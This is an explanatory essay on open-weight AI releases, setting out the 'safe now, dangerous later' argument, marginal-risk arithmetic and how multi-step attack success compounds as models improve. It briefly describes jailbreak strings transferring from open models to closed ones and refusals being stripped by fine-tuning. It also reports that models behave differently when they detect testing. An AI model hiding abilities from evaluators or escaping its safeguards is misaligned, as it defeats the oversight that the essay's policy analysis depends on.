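# How the risk of releasing AI model weights grows with the models' capability

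## What the "safe now, dangerous later" position claims

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that determine how it turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. A developer sets them through training, in which a program repeatedly adjusts the numbers until the model does its tasks well. Training the largest language models (the systems behind chatbots) costs many millions of dollars, but the resulting weights can be stored in a file. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) puts the file's usual size at under 256 gigabytes, small enough to pass from person to person without a trace. Anyone with the file, a description of the model's structure and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's knowledge.

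Some developers publish that file, producing an open-weight model that anyone can download, run and modify. Others keep the file on their own servers and let customers send requests through an interface, and their models are called closed. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* explains that developers of open-source models, in the strict sense, also disclose the training data and code. In debate, many people say "open source" when they mean open weights.

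Many people who work on AI believe that today's open-weight models add little danger but that more capable ones may add a great deal. This "safe now, dangerous later" position matters because publishing weights is irreversible.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

If a user gets a closed model to help with a cyberattack, the developer can see the traffic, ban the account and retrain the model to decline such requests. Every customer then gets the corrected version because the developer runs the only copies. In the worst case, the developer can take the model out of service. Such measures, along with filters that block harmful requests or answers, are called safeguards.

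Very little of this protection still works once the weights are published. A filter that runs alongside a model is ordinary software, and whoever runs the model can switch it off. Seger and colleagues note that users of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, could remove its safety filter by deleting one line of code. Refusals that come from training are stored in the weights, so removing them takes more work, usually some fine-tuning (further training on a small set of chosen examples), but this is not much of an obstacle. In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel counted thousands of versions of advanced open-weight models on the sharing site Hugging Face from which users had deliberately removed the refusals. A developer can publish a repaired version, but people with harmful aims have good reason to keep the old one.

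Publishing a model's weights can also weaken the safeguards of closed models. Seger and colleagues describe a case in which researchers used the weights of two open models to compute strings of characters that, when added to a request, made the models comply with it. The same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic.

Weights kept private can still leak. Meta restricted its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, and the weights leaked within about a week. Irene Solaiman reports in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) that Stable Diffusion's weights leaked 12 days after its developer first offered hosted access. Still, a developer can correct a bad decision about a closed model once it notices the mistake, but it cannot take back weights it has released.

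### The three claims

On this view, open-weight models released so far add little risk, but some future ones may add a great deal. The decision to publish a model's weights should therefore depend on evidence about that model, not on a general rule for or against openness.

The claim that present models add little risk is about marginal risk, the harm a release causes beyond what would have happened without it. A person who could get the same help from a search engine, a closed model or last year's open model gains little from a new one. Someone can accept this claim and still believe that AI misuse is already a serious problem.

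The position holds only that some future models may be too dangerous to release. Seger and colleagues argued that for certain highly capable models the risks of publication could outweigh the benefits, and that developers should not publish those models, "at least not initially". Such models might become safe to release later, as society's defences and the available safety mechanisms improve. On that view, whether a model is too dangerous to release depends on the state of the world's defences at the time.

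People who accept the third claim disagree about whether to judge a model's capability relative to other models or in absolute terms. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends comparing each release with existing tools, and reserving the most intensive testing, outside audits and monitoring for open models that exceed the best closed ones. Seger and colleagues chose an absolute test. They wrote of "highly capable" models rather than "frontier" ones because the frontier moves and a model some way behind it can still be dangerous. Suppose last year's best closed model could help with serious attacks, but its developer's safeguards kept that in check. An open model that matches it this year would not stand out by the relative standard, even though it offers the same help with no safeguards.

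### From GPT-2 to the July 2026 statement

OpenAI took an early form of this position in February 2019, when it announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (essentially, weights). In *Better language models and their implications* (2019), OpenAI said it would publish only a much smaller version because it feared the full model would be used for fake news, impersonation and automated spam. It expected such concerns to "grow over time". OpenAI then released GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months. In *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), its researchers reasoned that larger models wrote more coherent text and so had more potential for misuse, and that experience with a smaller model could inform the decision about the next.

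The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, criticised OpenAI that same month for hinting at dangers without backing them up.

By the end of the nine months, researchers at Cornell University had asked people to rate the credibility of GPT-2's text out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91, so the last doubling in size raised credibility much less than the one before. OpenAI cited this small increase as a reason to release the full model. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to produce propaganda, but OpenAI had found "no strong evidence of misuse so far". It added that it could not be aware of every threat and that motivated groups could build such models themselves. GPT-2 was an easy test of the position because it was weak by later standards and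 nobody had a way to count covert misuse.

Dario Amodei, who signed the GPT-2 announcement, later co-founded Anthropic, which makes the closed model Claude. By the time he testified to a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023, his concern had moved from fake text to weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts testing whether AI systems could supply the hard-to-find steps in making a biological weapon. Amodei (2023), in *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, reported that systems at the time could fill in some steps, "incompletely and unreliably", and that extrapolating two or three years ahead suggested a substantial risk that systems would fill in all of them. He warned that bad actors could repurpose open models if powerful enough ones appeared.

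Asked about open source at the hearing, he called the risks of open models released so far "relatively limited" but the direction of travel "a very dangerous path", according to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-108*. He also gave dates for biological risk, which is rare in this debate, telling senators to focus on 2025 and 2026, with some chance of 2024. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist and longtime champion of open source who testified beside him, agreed that governments should require careful evaluation before future releases. Bengio thought the timing was much less certain, and could be a few years or a couple of decades.

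Seger and colleagues set out the whole position in a paper a few months later. They argued that open-sourcing had brought substantial net benefits to date, that current models arguably fell short of the critical level for the most extreme risks, that some models in the near future might reach it, and that developers should use rigorous risk assessment to decide whether to release a model. They also said assessors must test what a model could do after someone has fine-tuned it for harm, as well as what it does at release, a requirement that the GPT-2 experiment had only touched on.

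The latest major statement of this position came from Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei, in a reply to critics that the company published on 27 July 2026. That month, US officials were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models after the release of Kimi K3, which came close to the best American systems at a fraction of the cost. According to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban*, critics accused Anthropic of using safety concerns to protect its closed-model business when it declined to join an industry letter defending open weights. Amodei wrote that the company had never advocated a ban, and that open-weight models without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". He said open models potentially carry more risk than closed ones, since guardrails and monitoring are hard to apply and nobody can recall the weights. He proposed mandatory testing,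 before release, of all sufficiently capable models, open and closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment risk is the risk that a model pursues aims its developers did not intend). Less capable models would be exempt. He added that the testing would have to be global and include China to be effective.

In 2023 Amodei told senators where the scaling of open models was heading. By 2026 his emphasis had shifted, and he wrote that whether open models pose an increased risk should "emerge from testing, rather than be decided in advance". Anthropic has a commercial interest in rules that affect rivals that release open models, which is a reason to look closely at how any such test works. That interest does not count against the argument itself, which Seger and colleagues, most of them at universities and research institutes, had made on the same grounds.

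### Two rival views

Some people think openness makes society safer however capable the models become. They point to open-source software, where publishing code lets many people find and fix flaws. They also argue that outside researchers can examine an open model in ways a closed developer may never permit, and that a world dependent on a few closed models has a few points of failure, any of which a thief could breach. The July 2026 industry letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), argues that defenders need models as good as the attackers', though it concedes "real and distinct risks". The Wilson Center's *The Paramount Importance of Open Models for American AI* objects to treating open models as a weapons threat, because the hard limits on building a biological or chemical weapon are hands-on skill, laboratories, materials and equipment, none of which text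 supplies.

The two sides disagree about whether defence keeps pace with offence. Seger and colleagues expect it to fall behind as models improve. Maintainers can usually fix a flaw in ordinary software and distribute the fix. A flaw in a model can take long research to understand, and a fix may never reach the copies already in circulation. Amodei fears that a capable model could help someone make a pandemic virus quickly, while vaccines and other defences take years. The optimists have a stronger case in software, where defenders can scan their own code with the same model an attacker uses. So the answer may well differ from one kind of harm to another, and a claim about every level of capability in every field is hard to defend.

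The opposite view is that open models have already passed the dangerous level. Few writers say this outright. A post from February 2026, *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, comes near. It opposes regulating open models today but holds that real risks from them are already emerging. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) report in the second *International AI Safety Report* that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Open models were close behind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an August 2025 test of hands-on biological knowledge on which OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b scored 1.2 percentage points below the company's best closed model. The top models, some of them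 open, came within five points of the estimated score of human experts. If closed models needed safeguards at that level, open models at nearly the same level are already available without dependable safeguards.

That inference is open to doubt for two reasons. "Could not rule out" is a weaker finding than "does help", and a good score on questions about laboratory work may not translate into a novice's success in the lab. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI fine-tuned it for malicious tasks and, according to Özcan and colleagues, concluded that it was not substantially more dangerous than models already available. That conclusion covers only the risk added by one release. If the available models were already dangerous, each new one would add little risk, but the danger would remain.

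### What the position predicts, and what it leaves open

Each of the three views implies something observable. If "safe now, dangerous later" is right, people using the newest open models should at first do little harm that they could not have done before, then measurably more once the models pass some level of capability. Misuse of open models should also increasingly exceed misuse of equally capable closed ones, because safeguards matter more when models can do more harm. If openness always protects, defenders should gain at least as much as attackers from every release, including releases of the strongest models. If open models have already become dangerous, careful studies should find that they give novices substantial help in causing harm today.

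Amodei's forecast has fared reasonably well so far. He named 2025 and 2026, and in 2025 several companies found they could no longer rule out serious help to novices, though that falls short of his prediction that systems might supply every missing step. Other versions of the position are harder to test. In 2019 OpenAI expected concerns to grow, and in 2023 Seger and colleagues thought it prudent to assume that the next generation might be dangerous. A warning about the next generation can be repeated indefinitely, and it guides a decision only if someone specifies in advance which test result would mean that the danger has arrived.

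Four unknowns prevent us from saying so. One is the shape of the curve relating capability to harm. GPT-2's credibility scores rose by smaller amounts as the model grew, and a smooth curve like that would give society time to react. Seger and colleagues write of a "critical line", which suggests a more abrupt change.

It is also uncertain where today's open models fall on the curve. Finding out would require comparing what people can do with an open model to what they could do without it, and the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations do not make this comparison systematically. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), by researchers at the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank, cautions against taking the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse as a sign of safety.

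Someone then has to notice that models have become dangerous. The same researchers think this may happen only after a dangerous model has been released and misused. Testing before release could reveal the danger earlier, but Bengio and colleagues report that models increasingly behave differently when they can tell they are being tested, which could hide dangerous abilities. Some developers also publish little evidence for outsiders to judge. Özcan and colleagues point out that within weeks of gpt-oss's release, DeepSeek and Alibaba released open models of similar ability without comparable evaluations.

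Whoever notices must also be able to act. Before release, the developer usually decides alone, and no shared standard binds developers in different countries. After release, nobody can recall the model, so the remaining options are to strengthen the targets or catch the attackers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the forecasting scenario *AI 2027*, expects catching the attackers to be enough, because by the time open models become truly dangerous, governments and companies will use far stronger closed systems to find and stop anyone misusing them. The February 2026 post's author replied that this would take worldwide surveillance of people who use open models, which no single country could impose and few AI leaders are willing to advocate.

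## How the added risk of a release is calculated

The added risk of a release, or marginal risk, is the difference between the risk when a developer publishes a model's weights and the risk if it had not. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) set out a way to make this comparison, and many later analyses of marginal risk start from it. (A foundation model is a large model that developers adapt to many uses.) The method comes from threat modelling, in which computer-security specialists work out who might attack a system, how, and with what resources. Most of the paper's 25 authors were academics, but some worked at Meta, Hugging Face and EleutherAI, which publish or host open models.

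### The six steps

Kapoor and colleagues ask anyone who claims that open models increase some kind of misuse to work through six steps:

1. Identify the threat. Name the misuse, the people who would attempt it, their resources and their method. A lone hacker and a state agency work so differently that a claim about "cyberattacks" in general is too loose to check.
2. Describe the existing risk. Criminals sent phishing emails and governments ran propaganda campaigns before open models existed, and the analyst needs to know how much harm they already did.
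3. Describe the existing defences, such as spam filters, police work and laws against distributing certain images.
4. Look for evidence that open models add risk to that picture. A model that recites biology from Wikipedia adds nothing, and an email filter may stop a phishing message whoever wrote it.
5. Ask how easily society could defend against the addition. Defences change in response to new threats, and open models may help to build them.
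6. State the uncertainties and assumptions, including any guess about how fast models will improve.

They tried the steps on two cases. The first was attackers using a model to find flaws in software. Attackers already had automated tools for this, defenders ran the same tools, and the team knew of no evidence that anyone had used an open model maliciously in this way, so it rated the added risk as low. The second was people using image models to make sexual pictures of real people without their consent. Photoshop had long made this possible, but open image models let someone train a version on a particular person's face and pass it to people with no skill. Nobody can withdraw those models, and many run on a phone, so the team found considerable added risk. Even in early 2024, then, it was fair to call open models safe with respect to some harms but not others.

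Kapoor and colleagues gave software flaws a low rating on the assumption that defenders would keep better access than attackers to the best tools, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence.

### What earlier studies left out

Kapoor and colleagues then chose one published study for each of seven kinds of misuse and checked it against the six steps. Only the study on computer-generated images of child sexual abuse covered every step. Of the others, two offered some evidence of added risk and four offered none.

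One of the four was the 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues, the fullest case for caution at the time. On cyberattacks, it described the creation of malware in broad terms without identifying the attackers or saying how much damage malware already did. It also did not compare an open model with a web search or with a closed model whose safeguards someone had evaded. The biosecurity study clearly defined its threat, an untrained person obtaining a pandemic virus, but did not compare the model's help with what that person could find online. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, called an MIT study with this gap "a cautionary tale" in its summary of the framework. The disinformation study showed that models make propaganda cheaper to write. It left out the cost of spreading propaganda through fake accounts that platforms keep trying to shut down, which Kapoor and colleagues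 thought was probably larger.

Kapoor and colleagues noted that these gaps do not show that the studies were wrong. A study without a baseline leaves the added risk unknown, and that risk may be large.

### The formula

The framework is in words, but its main steps translate into arithmetic. For each threat:

added risk = (N₁ × p₁ − N₀ × p₀) × H

N₁ is the number of attempts per year with the model available, and p₁ is the share that succeed. N₀ and p₀ are the same quantities without the model. H is the average harm per success, in money, lives or some other unit. Steps 2 and 3 of the framework give N₀ and p₀, step 4 gives N₁ and p₁, and the new defences in step 5 lower p₁ or H. The total added risk of a release is the sum of the results for every threat.

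Suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt some attack and 0.10% of them succeed, or one a year. A new open model raises the success rate to 0.15%, which adds 0.5 successes a year. If each success causes $10 million of damage, the release adds $5 million of damage a year. Now suppose an earlier open model had already raised the rate to 0.14%. The same release then adds only 0.1 successes, or $1 million of damage, a year.

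If the new model also leads more people to try, doubling attempts to 2,000, there are three successes a year, two more than under the first baseline. The extra attempts alone would have added 1.0 and the higher success rate alone 0.5. The remaining 0.5 arises because the extra attempts also succeed at the higher rate.

*Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) applies this arithmetic to nine kinds of cyberattack. Following the method of a companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), it first estimates yearly losses when attackers make little or no use of AI. It then estimates how AI changes four quantities: the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance of success and the damage per success. The paper calls the ratio p₁/p₀ "efficacy uplift" and N₁/N₀ "volume uplift". In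 the example these are 1.5 and 2, so successes triple.

Ratios make it easier to see how much depends on the harm that already exists:

added risk = existing risk × (volume uplift × efficacy uplift − 1)

With an existing risk of one success a year, this gives 1 × (2 × 1.5 − 1) = 2, as before. A model that raises the successes of a very common crime by a tenth may add much more harm than one that triples the successes of a rare crime. Any error in the estimate of existing risk causes a proportional error in the result.

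A more capable model can change every term on the "with" side. It affects the success rate most directly. An attack usually has several stages, such as getting into a network and then moving through it, and the attacker has to complete all of them. Murray and colleagues therefore estimated the chance of completing each stage, given success at the one before, and multiplied the results. Capability raises the number of attempts by enabling people who lacked the skill to attack, or by saving time for those who had it. It can also raise the harm per success, if attackers who used to rob small firms can now rob large ones, and the formula then needs a separate H for each side. If each success in the doubled-attempts case did 20% more damage, the release would add $26 million a year instead of $20 million.

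The team estimated that unrestricted use of the best AI of late 2025 raised expected losses in seven of the nine cases and lowered them in two. No single factor drove the increase across the cases. The number of attempts per attacker was never the largest factor, because more attacks draw more police attention and need more infrastructure. The team attributed the two decreases partly to AI tools hindering skilled attackers and partly to a quirk of its method, in which language models standing in for experts supplied most of the figures.

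Some calculations leave out any change in the number of attempts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) multiplies attempts, damage and the chance of success, and subtracts the result without AI from the result with it. It assumes a fixed number of attempts a year, and that a model affects risk only by saving attackers time. The paper acknowledges that some of its assumptions are false but argues that cautious inputs can compensate. The inputs would have to be very cautious, because in the example, holding attempts at 1,000 gives an added risk of 0.5 successes when the true figure is 2.0.

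### The choice of baseline

Marginal risk is measured against what would have happened without the release, so analysts have to choose a baseline to represent that. The table uses the first example, with 1,000 attempts a year and a release that brings the success rate to 0.15%. All the figures are invented.

| What attackers would use otherwise | Success rate without the release | Successes added per year |
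|---|---|---|
| Web search | 0.10% | 0.5 |
| A closed model whose safeguards mostly work | 0.11% | 0.4 |
| An earlier open model | 0.14% | 0.1 |
| A stronger closed model whose safeguards attackers can evade | 0.16% | 0 |

The last row is zero because attackers would go on using the closed model.

A comparison with web search measures the risk added by AI as a whole, including every earlier model. This usually gives the largest figure, but a model that mostly repeats what is online can still look harmless. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve people's access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone.

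Comparing a new model with existing open models measures how much risk its release adds. OpenAI relied heavily on this comparison when it concluded that gpt-oss was not substantially more dangerous than the models already available. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) simulated an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget of over a million dollars. They trained the model to stop refusing requests, then trained it further on biology and hacking tasks. On OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model scored roughly the same as other open models or slightly higher, except on a new test of laboratory troubleshooting, where it scored clearly higher. On four outside tests, it scored about three to five points above DeepSeek's R1 model on average.

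That comparison probably overstated the added risk of gpt-oss, since the team did not give the rival models the same malicious training. It was also imprecise, because some of the scores had margins of error several points wide. The scores also don't measure how easy a model is to run or adapt, which could affect the number of attempts.

According to OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the company's safety advisers also considered whether the fine-tuned model reached the "High" level in OpenAI's own rules, which for biology means giving novices meaningful help to create known threats. They concluded that it did not. Unlike a comparison with existing models, this test would catch a dangerous model that adds little risk because existing models are already dangerous. Each release also becomes part of the next one's baseline, which is why *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial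 Intelligence* (2025) advises against relying only on comparisons with models already available.

The added risk measured against a closed model depends almost entirely on how well that model's safeguards work. For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that does not refuse requests. They used this version as an upper limit on what an attacker could get from o3 by tricking it or by splitting a harmful task into innocent-looking questions. On OpenAI's own tests, gpt-oss beat it only once, by one point. But an ordinary attacker may get much less out of o3, so this comparison makes an open release look safer.

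The opposite assumption can make a similar model look dangerous. In 2026 SaferAI tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 was only a few months behind the closed models GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks. It refused none of the hacking tasks or potentially harmful biology tasks, whereas Claude refused so often that SaferAI could not finish the cyber test. GLM-5.2 may therefore help attackers a great deal if they cannot get past Claude's refusals, but it adds little for those who can.

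*An Example Safety Case* measures the value of imperfect safeguards by the time it takes to evade them. Someone who works for 60 days with a guarded model and spends 20 of them getting around the safeguards does as well as someone who works for 40 days with an unguarded one. The better the safeguards, the closer the guarded model's help comes to zero. With an open model whose refusals somebody has already removed, the time lost to safeguards is close to zero.

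Attackers will use the best tool they can get, which differs from one attacker to another. A criminal group that can trick closed models has a high baseline and gains little from an open release, while a novice who gives up at the first refusal has a low baseline and could gain more. A single figure for a model's marginal risk is therefore an average over attackers, and most analysts do not say which attackers they have in mind. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* proposes that, before testing, developers describe the attacker's technical skill, subject knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time.

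### Whether anyone can fill in the numbers

The main criticism of this calculation is that hardly anyone has measured its terms. Murray and colleagues explain that attackers publish very little, and mostly about attacks that worked. Victims hide attacks to protect their reputations and cannot report the ones they never noticed. Without a count of failed attempts, nobody can calculate a success rate.

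Expert judgement fills some of the gap. For one of the nine cases, a ransomware attack on a small company, Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity specialists, nine of whom took part. Their estimates varied much more for the number of attackers and the damage than for the chances of success, and the spread in those quantities widened as the hypothetical AI became more capable. The language models playing experts gave lower estimates, and their figures for the overall increase in risk could be more than ten times lower. The team advises against basing decisions on its exact numbers yet. NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, writes in *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* that quantifying the marginal risks and benefits would be "extremely difficult" even if one could predict perfectly how well future models will perform.

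The added risk of rare catastrophes is even harder to calculate. If a type of disaster has not happened in 50 years, the record is compatible with a yearly chance of almost 6% or of one in a million. We cannot tell from past incidents whether a new model has doubled a chance that small. Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their framework covers only known kinds of misuse.

People who build these estimates reply that a developer who calls a release acceptable has already made assumptions about attempts, success rates and harm, and that without an estimate those assumptions stay hidden. Murray and colleagues argue that publishing specific numbers lets experts find exactly where they disagree, and point out that nuclear power and aviation moved from verbal to numerical risk assessment over time. *An Example Safety Case* also argues that uncertain models are better than none, but warns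 that overly cautious estimates may raise false alarms and burden companies needlessly. For events that have never happened, an analyst can break the path to disaster into stages and look for evidence on each.

This reply is stronger for ransomware than for pandemics. Ransomware gangs attack often enough that analysts can use new data to correct a bad estimate within a year or two. Breaking an unprecedented attack into stages helps only if there is evidence about those stages, and the number of people who would attempt one remains a guess.

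Another defence is that a release decision may not need the full calculation. If a new model is no better than one already available and attracts no new attackers, the term in brackets is zero and the size of H does not matter. OpenAI made roughly this argument for releasing gpt-oss. The argument is sound if the models are equal, but tests can only show that they are close, and a small difference still matters for the worst harms. Suppose ten groups a year attempt an attack that would do $1 trillion of damage. Raising their chance of success by a hundredth of a percentage point adds an expected $1 billion of damage a year, and tests with margins of error several percentage points wide cannot detect a change that small.

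The decision therefore often depends on what to do when the added risk is unknown. Kapoor and colleagues would have governments consider further restrictions once research has reduced the uncertainty and shown the added risk to be significant, and they warn that rules written too early could place a heavy burden on open developers. Their framework has no way to weigh the added risk against the benefits, so they do not claim that it can settle a release decision. David Krueger, a machine-learning professor at the Canadian institute Mila, told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but cannot show that it is safe. If he is right, a rule that restricts releases only after proof of added risk would allow some releases that a rule requiring proof of safety would block, and nobody can undo a release.

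## Why a steady gain in ability could bring a sudden rise in risk

The formula for added risk has terms for the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the harm of each success. None of these has to grow at the same rate as a model's capability. Models can improve by a similar amount with every release while the harm people do with them stays close to zero, then climbs within a few releases. So someone can expect a "critical line", as Seger and colleagues did in 2023, without believing that the models themselves will change suddenly.

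### Attacks in which every step must work

Murray and colleagues multiplied together the chances of completing each stage of an attack, and the result depends heavily on the number of stages. If an attack has n stages and the attacker has a probability q of completing each one, regardless of what happened at the others, the chance of completing the whole attack is qⁿ.

The table shows this for one step, eight steps and 32 steps, assuming that each generation of models halves the failure rate per step. The simulated corporate break-in in *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), has 32 steps.

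| Generation | Failure rate per step | Success at 1 step | Success at 8 steps | Success at 32 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20% | 80% | 17% | 0.08% |
| B | 10% | 90% | 43% | 3.4% |
| C | 5% | 95% | 66% | 19% |
| D | 2.5% | 97.5% | 82% | 44% |
| E | 1.25% | 98.75% | 90% | 67% |

Progress on a single step appears to slow, with the last generation adding barely one percentage point. Across all the generations, though, the chance of completing the long attack rises from about one in 1,300 to two in three. GPT-2's credibility scores also rose by less and less as the model grew, but a flattening curve is reassuring only if the harm takes a single step.

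Economists have used this arithmetic for decades. Kremer's *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993) is named after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, a machine with thousands of other components. In the model, a product passes through n tasks, and a worker's skill is the average share of the product's value that survives their task. Multiplying the skills together gives the output, so small differences in skill produce large differences in what firms and countries earn. With 32 tasks, making every worker 1% better raises output by more than a third.

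Improving one worker is also worth more when the others are already good. In an attack, a model that fixes the attacker's one weak step helps most if the attacker is competent at all the others. But a single step the model cannot help with, such as hands-on laboratory work, limits the whole attack's chance of success. If an attacker has a 99% chance at each of 31 steps and a 10% chance at the last, the attack succeeds about 7% of the time.

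Kremer assumed that quantity cannot replace quality, so a restaurant cannot substitute two mediocre chefs for one good one. In software, quantity often can replace quality, because an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself, using tools) can retry a failed step by using more computing power. If the agent succeeds at a step 90% of the time and gets one independent retry, both tries fail only 1% of the time. The retry raises the success rate per step to 99% and the chance of completing 32 steps from 3.4% to 72%, without any improvement in the model. AISI found that agents' performance on its simulated attacks improved without levelling off as it gave them more computing power.

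### Where independence fails

Real retries help less than that, because a model that fails at something once will often fail at it again. The best evidence comes from METR, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, which runs each model several times on the same software tasks. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results for 228 tasks and 26 models. If the outcome of each run depended only on the model and the length of the task, a model's runs on a task should have been all successes or all failures about 60% of the time, but the actual figure was 83%. These were whole tasks and not steps of an attack, but failures probably repeat in a similar way for attack steps. If a retry succeeds on only half of the failed steps, a 90% success rate per step becomes 95% and the 32-step attack works 19% of the time. If it succeeds on one in ten, the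 attack works about 5% of the time. A failed try may also alert defenders, who can then close the route.

Differences between targets make the rise in risk more gradual. Suppose an agent completes each step of an attack 99% of the time on half of all networks and 81% of the time on the other half. The average is still 90%, but the agent now succeeds in about 36% of attacks instead of 3.4%, and nearly all its successes are on the easier networks. Harm therefore starts earlier and grows in stages, as agents become able to attack harder classes of target.

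*RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measured success along a chain directly by testing four models on simulated networks in which an agent had to break into three machines in turn. Between a quarter and a half of the runs that got past the first machine failed later, as the arithmetic would suggest. But every model was more likely to get through both remaining machines after passing the first than it was to pass the first. The first machine may have been harder, or some networks may have been easier for a model throughout.

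How sudden the rise would be in calendar time depends on the same question. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it completes with 50% success, where length is how long the task takes a human. In 2025 it found that this horizon was doubling about every seven months. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (Ord, 2025) showed that METR's results fitted a simple rule in which each minute of human work carries the same chance of failure, so doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. Under that rule, if the horizon doubles every seven months, the chance of completing a given long task rises from 0.1% to 50% in about 23 months.

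That is probably too fast, at least on average. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) found that the tasks models complete 80% of the time are four to six times shorter than those they complete half the time. Ord's rule implies they would be about three times shorter. Ord withdrew the rule in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Gus Hamilton found that a failure rate that falls as the task proceeds fits the data better. On Hamilton's typical curve for AI agents, the same climb takes about 39 months.

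Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, then proved that METR's curve cannot show what Hamilton and Ord inferred from it. If every task has a constant failure rate but some tasks are harder than others, the average over all tasks looks exactly as if the rate were falling. Comparing repeated runs of the same task can help separate the two explanations. For five leading models on METR's older task set, Zhao found evidence against a failure rate that stays level or falls during a task, but this relied on assumptions that cannot be tested with METR's data. On the newer set, the result depended on how METR had obtained the human completion times.

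The two explanations imply different kinds of rise. If the variation lies between tasks, total harm across many varied targets could grow over several years, while the risk to any one kind of target, such as firms that all run the same software, could go from negligible to serious much faster.

### More people able to try

More capable models can also increase the number of attackers, and that number can grow far more than the success rate, which cannot exceed 100%. Suppose that hacking ability follows a bell curve and that an attack requires ability four standard deviations above the average (a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread). About 32 people in a million qualify. If a model makes up for one standard deviation of missing skill, about 1,350 in a million do, and if the next model makes up for another, nearly 23,000 do. Together, these two equal improvements multiply the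 number of people able to carry out the attack by about 700. Real skill may not follow a bell curve, but the effect is similar wherever few people are at the top and many are just below.

Only a tiny fraction of the people able to carry out an attack would want to. Dario Amodei is concerned because the people who want to do harm have mostly not been the ones able to do it. In an essay quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, he imagines "a genius in everyone's pocket" who removes the need for expertise in making a biological weapon, and expects unskilled attackers to gain the most. If motive is more common among the unskilled, the number of attackers would grow even faster than the number of capable people.

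Open weights matter more to this mechanism than to the way success rates multiply across steps, because the people who newly become able to cause harm are mostly novices, and even imperfect safeguards on a closed model can keep novices out. For this reason, the *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* recommends that developers treat an open model as crossing a danger threshold at a lower measured capability than a closed one. More kinds of people can use and modify an open model, and nobody controls the setting in which they do so.

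Of the six attacker attributes in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a model can substitute for technical skill and subject knowledge, and it can save time. Attackers still need money, organisation and infrastructure, so the pool of capable attackers is smaller than the number of people with access to a skilled model. Any estimate of the difference is a guess, as the wide spread in Murray and colleagues' expert estimates showed. The attacker-pool argument has the largest potential effect of any in this debate, but it rests on some of the weakest data.

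### Attacks that run without people

A human attacker has a limited number of working hours. Someone who works 2,000 hours a year and needs 100 hours for each intrusion can carry out 20 a year. If a model does 80% of the work, the same person can carry out 100. At 90% they can carry out 200, and at 99%, 2,000. Moving from 80% to 90% doubles the number of attacks, but the slightly smaller gain from 90% to 99% multiplies it by ten. With full automation, computing power, money and the supply of targets limit the number of attacks instead of the person's time.

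The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio et al., February 2026) describes a case from November 2025 in which an AI developer reported that an attacker had used its models to automate 80–90% of the effort of an intrusion, with people making only the critical decisions. The report explains that agents could not yet carry out the whole process because, over long sequences, they lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. By spring 2026, the strongest closed models were finishing AISI's 32-step attack in some of their attempts.

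The last few human steps in an attack may be automated together. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and Immorlica, 2026) models firms that divide a chain of linked steps between people and AI. Having a person check and hand over work is costly, so firms save most when neighbouring steps all go to AI, and a firm may give AI a step that a person does better if the steps around it are already automated. The gains depend on both the number of suitable steps and how they cluster, and the return on better AI can be uneven, following a J-shaped curve. The paper is about ordinary businesses, but if attackers face similar costs, models that automate scattered steps would add little risk, while a model that fills the remaining gaps could add a great deal.

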